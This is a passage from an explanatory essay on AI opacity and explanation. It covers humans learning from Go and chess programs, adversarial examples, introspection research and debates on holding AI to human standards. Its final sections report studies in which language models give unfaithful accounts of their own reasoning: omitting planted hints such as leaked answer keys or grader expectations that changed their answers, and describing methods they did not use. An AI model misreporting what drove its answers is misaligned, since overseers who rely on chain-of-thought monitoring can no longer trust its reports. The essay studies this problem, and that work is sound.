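In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". People learned quickly from the programs, which might not have been possible if Ke were right.

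In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's preferred move. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100, so a move that gave a 49 per cent chance scored 97 if the program's move gave 52 per cent. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

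Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues looked for the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to make its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database, and found that after 2016 this move tended to come earlier in the game. The study's estimates, which compare moves by the same player at the same stage of the game, imply that a novel move scored about 0.61 points less than other moves before the programs appeared, and only about 0.09 points less afterwards.

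Perhaps the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from the program's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Quality rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply.
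- Players also gave better replies when their opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

Memory therefore cannot explain the whole improvement. The programs probably caused it, though a comparison of dates alone does not prove this. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Those peers gained skill, but someone can learn to play a good move without being able to explain why it is good.

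The programs may also have been less alien than Ke's remark suggests. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Programs trained without any human games had arrived at many of the openings people already played. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era, but less so to Lee's generation. The study's main measure covers only the first two moves, so it would miss an idea like move 37, but a map of the first 50 moves also showed no new clusters.

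AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its neural network. AlphaZero could not have learned these concepts from people, as language models might learn ours from our writing. People and AlphaZero presumably came to similar ideas because they were working on the same game.

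### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Those researchers looked for concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people lacked, then tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in its training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and at each step its network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along worse lines. For each candidate concept they solved this problem:

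minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the list for a rejected line, and v is the concept, also a list of numbers. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose three activations are 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 1 and 1 in the rejected one. The concept 0, 1, 0 gives 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so it picks out something that AlphaZero's plan increases. The inequality is reversed for things that a plan avoids. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the concept simple by leaving most entries at zero.

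This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. Two tests narrowed them down.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

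The second test was whether the concept was new. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

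Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without verbal explanations or names for the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
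| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour matters, though it looks pointless, because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Several moves later, White can therefore profitably give up the queen, the most valuable piece. Without the pawn's advance, the same line would leave White in a losing position. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster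 called the move "clever". Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but using it to prepare this kind of sacrifice was new.

A less successful concept was giving up material to gain space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected the right move in a later one, and apparently had not learned the general idea.

Four people are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would learn, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for surprising moves of any kind. A comparison group that studied surprising moves unrelated to these concepts would have helped to rule this out, but the study had none. The scoring could also underestimate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev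 and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. It names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. If players this strong needed hours of study to learn part of an idea, ordinary players may need a different kind of teaching.

The teachability test limits what the study can show about the larger question. If AlphaZero had a concept that no student could learn from examples, the researchers would have discarded it before any grandmaster saw it. Most of the discarded candidates may have been useless, but nobody knows whether they all were. The student was also an early version of AlphaZero, so the test may have kept ideas that people can't learn and rejected some that they can. The study is good evidence that people can learn some new concepts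 from a superhuman program, but it leaves open whether such a program also has concepts that people cannot learn.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that machines rely on something people cannot perceive comes from image classifiers, which are programs that identify what a picture shows. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, the classifier may label a photograph of a dog "cat" even though it still looks like a dog to us. Researchers used to regard such errors mostly as quirks of the classifiers.

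Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that many of the errors image classifiers make on slightly altered pictures come from their use of real patterns that people don't notice. They made tiny alterations to pictures so that an ordinary classifier misread them, then changed the labels to match the misreading. An altered picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "cat", so the collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could not have learned what cats look like from the visible content of the pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

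Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. They are useful because they tend to occur with the right label, and non-robust because a small change to the picture can make them indicate the wrong one. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well. An explanation that leaves out the invisible patterns misdescribes how the classifier works, so anyone who wants explanations in terms of ears and tails must train it differently.

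Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) qualified this result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which tested the invisible patterns with other training methods. On one set of pictures, a model trained on the patterns in the usual way, from labelled examples, did 65 per cent as well as one trained on the full pictures. When models learned by removing noise from images instead, the figure was only 14 per cent. Ears and tails remained useful under both methods. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one way of learning than real knowledge about cats.

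*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the patterns are less mysterious than they seem, because they are small details that accompany visible features, as a fine texture might accompany fur. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use predictive patterns from those that only exploit a blind spot in one model.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a rival account, which traces at least some of the errors to the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so a change aimed at one feature can disturb another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. It finds that training a network to resist adversarial images makes it drop the non-robust features, which leaves fewer features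 to overlap. The origin of adversarial images is still an open question.

A system may well pick up a real signal in a scan that no doctor can see, but it may also pick up a shortcut that fails in the next hospital. Doctors can find out which by checking its predictions on patients from elsewhere. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use the invisible patterns themselves if they could recognise them. For predicting survival, they presumably would, as long as the patterns kept working. People cannot perceive the evidence here, but they understand what it is evidence for.

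### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe their concepts without oversimplifying them, and suggested that a truly new concept may need a new term. In 2025 Been Kim, who worked on that study, proposed with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos that people coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. They argue that people and AI models divide up the world differently, so existing words will often misdescribe what a model is doing. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to have a precise meaning.

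Researchers can add a word to a language model by giving the word its own list of numbers, like the lists the model has for every other word in its vocabulary. They then adjust only the new numbers, using examples of what the word should mean. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim made one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made its answers more varied.

In a second test later that year, working with Oyvind Tafjord, they trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model to say what each word meant. To check each description, they put it into an instruction in place of the new word and looked at whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions worked even though they contained words that people saw as unrelated to the concept, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass the test without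 helping a person understand the concept.

Both tests also began with concepts that people already had, such as length and flattery. Learning a concept that only the machine has is harder, and having a word for it is not enough. Pierucci and colleagues point out that having a word for something is separate from being able to represent it. Russian, for example, has different basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers, who call both "blue", can easily see the difference. If engineers named an unfamiliar pattern in patients' blood results, doctors could refer to it by name. To show that the doctors had learned the concept, someone would have to give them examples, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions, and test whether they could recognise the pattern in new patients.

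### What a score can settle

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test there than in science or medicine. A grandmaster who doubts the bishop's detour can play the position out. Predictions of how long a patient will survive can be checked in a somewhat similar way, though it takes years. Doctors could learn a new warning sign from a machine and later confirm it from patients' records.

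Even in games, people value more than winning. Beheim notes that the programs' advice doesn't account for elegance or excitement, because their only objective is to win. A player can understand Go fully and still prefer a beautiful game to a slightly better chance of winning.

No final score shows whether patient A or patient B was the right choice. Suppose the hospital copied the grandmasters' test by letting its doctors study the system's past rankings and then counting how often they agreed with its rankings of new patients. Matching AlphaZero's moves is a fair measure of learning chess because AlphaZero wins, but high agreement here would show only that the doctors had learned to predict the system. If the system unfairly favoured patients from rich postcodes, the doctors who had absorbed that bias would score highest.

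## Whether human reasons are any less opaque

Suppose a surgeon wants patient A to have the liver and, when a colleague asks why, says only, "Experience tells me." Neuroscientists could not read the surgeon's reasons from a brain scan. Yet colleagues, patients and courts judge surgeons all the time. If an opaque process put a decision beyond criticism, they could not criticize the surgeon's decision any more than the AI system's.

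One may reply that the surgeon, unlike the system, could give the real reasons if pressed. That depends on how well people know their own reasons.

### How well people know why they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered the best-known evidence that people often do not know the reasons for their own choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

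In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

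Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by relying on a theory of what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. For example, someone might explain preferring a pair of stockings by its good knitting rather than its position on the right, because only the knitting seems a plausible reason. On this account, people's explanations are accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible.

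The experiments do not show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that they compared the knitting and be unaware only of what determined their choice. This distinction is fair, but it does not help the surgeon much. If B's accent caused the surgeon to decide against B, the hospital needs to know, whether or not the accent was part of the surgeon's deliberation.

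*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included suspicions reported afterwards.

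Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the original choice survived. People may usually be right about why they prefer a face, but a listener cannot tell whether an explanation is true from how fluent and confident it sounds.

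### Moral opinions

People might know their moral reasons better than their reasons for choosing a face or a pair of stockings, because moral questions matter more. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this on 160 people in a park, who rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

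The researchers asked participants to read out these answers and explain them. 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with strong opinions noticed reversals more often, but they still missed nearly a third of those made to answers at the very ends of the scale. The missed changes may still have had some effect, since *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that people felt less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration.

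The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgements mostly begin as quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. Haidt and two colleagues told 30 students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Most of the students called this wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many admitted that they could not explain their judgement but did not give it up.

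Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that many people did not believe Julie and Mark would be unharmed, so the risk of harm was still a reason for them. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is also a reason, even if a critic would like further justification for it. When the researchers excluded both groups, very few dumbfounded people remained.

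Choice blindness does not fit Haidt's theory perfectly either. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance, a reversed answer should have felt wrong to them.

The surgeon who says "experience tells me" resembles Haidt's students, but may have recognised in B the look of patients who do badly after surgery. Wood and Rebera argue that experienced people can see what a situation calls for without applying a rule they could write down. But if a surgeon can be right without being able to say why, so can a machine, at least about who will survive. Wood and Rebera would resist this comparison because they think machines lack this kind of judgement.

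### Evidence that people know more than this

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features, including size, kitchen and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

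The average correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. For choices between films it was 0.57. Many people in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high without these people. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

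Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. These observers did noticeably worse than the participants themselves. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves only by applying general theories, since the observers had such theories too.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. The housing studies asked only about features that participants could see and that were plausible reasons to rent a home, so they would not have revealed an influence like the position of the stockings. People may therefore know fairly well how they weighed the considerations in front of them, but miss influences they never thought of as considerations. The surgeon could probably say whether urgency counted for more than waiting time, but might not know that A's resemblance to an old friend had affected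 the decision.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence that people are often mistaken about their own motives to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
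2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have some right to an explanation, but they object to the demand to see a system's inner workings. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea that one can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. For example, people accept that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without asking which of her neurons fired. In a later paper, Zerilli notes that people generally explain even official, high-stakes decisions in these everyday psychological terms.

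An algorithm can offer something similar by listing the factors that counted and their weights, or by showing what would have changed the result. An insurer might tell a driver that driving less at night would have made the policy cheaper. The hospital's system might report that A would have ranked first if A's kidneys had been healthier. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides, though they would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and fair than people.

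The second step is the weak one, because if the surgeon and the system are equally opaque, the hospital could ask more of both. Behrends, Basl and Grant suggest a reason to do so in *What we owe to decision-subjects*: decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about. If the hospital ignored A's circumstances, it could not excuse itself by showing that a surgeon would have ignored them too.

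Hill's own objection is that the worry about AI never depended on humans being transparent. AI is opaque in a different way from humans, and the difference may matter even if neither is more opaque overall.

### How the surgeon differs from the system

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. One of their arguments concerns artefacts that malfunction because of a technical detail. For example, software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was about to stall would be roughly true, but investigators also had to know how it used the sensor.

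The same applies if the hospital's system mixes up two patients' scans. An engineer must be able to find the fault, especially if other hospitals use the same software. If the surgeon errs, the hospital can retrain the surgeon or ask for a second opinion without knowing how the surgeon's brain works. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument justifies letting engineers and investigators inspect the system, but it doesn't show that patient A needs a diagram of the network.

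Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the idea, that people have a right to privacy. That right would give a hospital a strong reason not to monitor the surgeon's every thought, even if it could, but the hospital need not worry about a ranking program's privacy.

The philosopher Uwe Peters has a different reply. People who give reasons for what they have done often then regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit those reasons. Suppose the surgeon says, "I favour A because A has waited longer." When another patient has waited longest next month, the surgeon has some motive to treat waiting time the same way, or to explain the change. The stated reason therefore helps colleagues predict what the surgeon will do. Peters argues that the systems that generate explanations for AI lack this self-regulation. If a program attached to the hospital's system prints "waiting time"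 as the main factor, the system will still compute the next ranking as it did before, whether or not waiting time actually affected the result.

Peters's point explains why asking people for reasons can be useful even when their accounts of the past are unreliable. Choice blindness offers some indirect support, since Hall and colleagues suspect that some participants might have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick. But a reason that becomes true later does not make the original explanation accurate. Patient A wants to know why this liver went to B, and the surgeon's good behaviour afterwards does not explain that decision.

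Peters's reply also does not help a surgeon who says only "experience tells me", because that answer commits the surgeon to almost nothing. The surgeon could cite experience for almost any decision about the next patient. The contrast with machines may also shrink, since a language model can take account of reasons it gave earlier in a conversation, and developers can store those reasons for later use. Researchers would have to test whether the model's stated reasons then govern what it does.

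The philosopher Seth Lazar's research group tests whether a model's moral judgements fit together. One objection is that such tests set a higher bar for AI than for humans, who are rarely coherent. Lazar replies in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that human incoherence is held in check by institutions that call people to account, informal pressure from others, and a "reasonable moral psychology". In the hospital, the surgeon may have to persuade a transplant committee to accept a hunch, and a surgeon whose hunches always favoured private patients would eventually face questions.

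This is a good reason to trust the surgeon within the hospital more than the surgeon alone. Much of that added trust depends on checks that the hospital can also build around a machine, such as a committee that can review and reject its rankings. Lazar's group is exploring whether AI systems could have similar versions of some of these checks. We have less reason to trust a machine that nobody reviews, or a surgeon whom nobody dares to question, than a surgeon whose work is reviewed by colleagues.

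### Assuming a mind like our own

Another difference, which no committee can remove, is that we assume a great deal about human strangers without any evidence from their past. We expect a new surgeon to know that patients fear death, to notice if someone on the operating table is in pain, and to find it absurd to choose a transplant recipient by the make of a scanner. We also know how surgeons usually go wrong. They get tired, defend their reputations and favour people like themselves, so hospitals limit working hours and ask for second opinions.

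These assumptions are much weaker for an AI system. The skin-cancer classifier that Mitchell described treated a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, and few people would have thought to warn a human trainee against that. The assumptions feel natural again when a system writes like a considerate doctor, and they may be partly justified, because language models learn from human writing. But because these models are trained to produce such writing, it is weaker evidence of a mind like ours than the same writing from a person would be.

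We also overestimate how well the assumptions work for people. Young (2022) describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who argue that people object more to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. The shoppers' denials about the stockings show how this could happen, since an observer who imagined making the same choice would probably have overlooked position too. The surgeon's colleagues can therefore miss a bias they share with the surgeon, because the surgeon's reasoning feels familiar.

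Still, people who assume that another person's mind is similar to their own are often right where it matters most. The surgeon's hunch about B might come from prejudice, but it is very unlikely to come from the file format of B's scan. The hospital has to check the system for both problems.

### Which ways of judging people carry over

Of the ways we judge human reasoning, checking track records carries over best to AI systems. A hospital can compare a surgeon's or a system's past predictions with what happened to the patients, without understanding how either made them. It can reasonably assume that a surgeon's skill with one group of patients will extend to similar groups, but it should test the system on each group separately, because it knows less about which differences will matter. But the system is easier to test, because the hospital can run it again on the same patient with only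 the postcode changed, whereas a surgeon would remember the case. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people to discover influences that individuals did not report.

Some of the value of cross-examining people extends to AI systems. If a colleague presses the surgeon and hears that B looked frail, the colleague can examine B. This is worth doing even if frailty was not the surgeon's real reason, because B's frailty bears on whether B should have the liver. The committee can likewise treat the system's reasons as claims to check. But it should not treat a confident tone or a wealth of detail as a sign of sincerity. In the experiment with the faces, these did not distinguish explanations of real choices from explanations of choices that people had never made.

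Accountability can carry over to AI systems only if people answer for the systems' decisions. The hospital can suspend both the surgeon and the system, but only the surgeon can apologise to A's family, lose a licence or dread having to explain another death. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines do not need such incentives, because they have no human motives to lead them astray. Perhaps a ranking program can't take a bribe, but penalties also give people a motive to look for mistakes. The system's vendor and the managers who rely on it can have that motive, so the hospital should decide in advance which of them must answer for a bad ranking.

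People extend some trust to strangers because they are human, and expect anyone who gives a reason to stand by it. Neither the trust nor the expectation carries over to AI systems. A hospital can rely on both when it hires a new surgeon, along with the surgeon's years of supervised training, but it has to rely on tests when it installs a new AI system.

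## Whether the reasons an AI system gives are the ones it acts on

Suppose the hospital's AI system is a language model, and it gives a reason for its ranking: "B should come first, because B is likely to live much longer with the new liver." The doctors can check B's prognosis and ask whether it outweighs A's greater need. But the model may have ranked B first because of a note in the file saying that a senior consultant preferred B. The doctors would then be arguing about a reason that did not affect the ranking.

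### Two texts and a computation

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It chooses each one by passing the text so far through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers the user.

The chain of thought can affect the answer because the model computes every later word from text that includes it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argues that the design of these models forces them to put their reasoning into words on difficult tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers between one word and the next, so a long calculation has to pass through the text.

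But a model need not write down everything that influences it. The consultant's note could affect every word of the chain of thought without appearing in it. Developers train models to write answers that suit their readers, and an answer may leave out things that the chain of thought includes. *Faithfulness* is how closely a stated rationale, in the chain of thought or the answer, matches what produced the answer.

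Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which justifies the answer but is not how the model reached it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

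The same researchers also found cases where the model's written working matched its internal computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the network represented the intermediate step that appeared in the written answer. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the output sometimes described doing a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. Their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, so they may have missed the calculation.

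### Planted hints

In an easier test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models changed their answers when the researchers changed only the order of the options, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly left out the order of the stockings when they explained their choices.

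*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so a long, careful-looking one may still omit what changed the answer. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

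Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought contained an acknowledgement of the hint 70 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

Much of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from differences in testing. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39 per cent of cases in Anthropic's experiment and 75 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. The 70 per cent average comes from using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A keyword search combined with three other models gave 83 per cent for the same cases.

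In a second study of the same models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the hint. The table shows both sets of results by type of hint.

| What the hint said | Chain of thought acknowledged it, by the judge (%) | Related words in the chain of thought but not the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 72.2 |
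| An expert favours this answer | 53.9 | 38.7 |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 56.2 |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4 | 62.7 |

The keyword search is crude because it counted words such as "consistent" and "source", which can appear for other reasons. This probably explains why the two columns agree so poorly in the first row. But the overall difference between the chain of thought and the answer is large. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

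Young suspects that the omissions are a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, and does not treat them as deliberate deception. A short answer also leaves out most of what went into it. Whatever the cause, the consultant's note could have determined the ranking without appearing in anything the doctors read.

Tests with planted hints also detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant. Models may mention helpful hints much less often than harmful ones. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

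### When the written steps do no work

Another way to test a chain of thought is to check whether the answer depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) checked each step for 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary for the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was over 90 per cent on school mathematics problems but 40 per cent when it judged whether a review was positive.

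If an AI system would have given the same answer without a step in its reasoning, there is less reason to think that the step produced the answer. The step may still be correct, just as someone who already knows that seven eights are 56 can write out a correct derivation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of the chain of thought to the difficulty of the task.

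A model's written moral reasoning could be a poorer guide to what produced its answer than its mathematical working is. A model may need to write out steps to estimate B's survival from forty test results, but it might choose B at once and then write a balanced discussion of need and benefit. These experiments used tasks with known answers, so they do not show whether this happens.

### Cross-examining moral arguments

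In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that had no clearly preferred answer. They treated a model's reasoning before each verdict and the justification in its answer as two separate arguments, and cross-examined the model on both.

The questions are based on the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who sorted everyday arguments into types and listed critical questions for each. "B should have the liver because B will live longer" is an argument from consequences. One can ask how likely that consequence is, what evidence supports it, and whether the choice would also have bad consequences. *Value-based practical reasoning* starts from a value, such as fairness, and proposes an action to promote it. One can ask whether another action would promote the value better, or whether the proposed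 one conflicts with other values.

The study had four steps:

1. The model wrote its reasoning, its verdict and its justification.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in each text and adapted that type's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the defence. They judged whether its claims were reasonable to believe, whether they bore on the conclusion, and whether they gave enough reason to accept it.

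This method needs no answer key, because a model can score well by defending either verdict. The models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means partly meeting the criteria. The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people settled the disagreements.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", but the models rarely contradicted themselves outright. A doctor who admits under questioning that A's need is a serious objection may be reasoning well, so it is debatable how bad these weak defences are. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from evasion.

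The researchers also found that models defended their reasoning better than their justifications. This held for all eight models whose reasoning they could score, but the gap was small, about 0.02 to 0.04 on most criteria. The gap may exist because answers written for users leave out trade-offs that the reasoning includes. The researchers could not rule out that their procedure caused it, because models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending that.

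Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used the same type of argument in only 58 to 80 per cent of dilemmas. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common type in both, but its share fell from about 72 per cent in the reasoning to 67 per cent in the justifications, while the share of arguments from consequences doubled from about 8 to 16 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text. Doctors who read only the justification might therefore conclude that the system had compared years of life, when its reasoning had been mostly about fairness.

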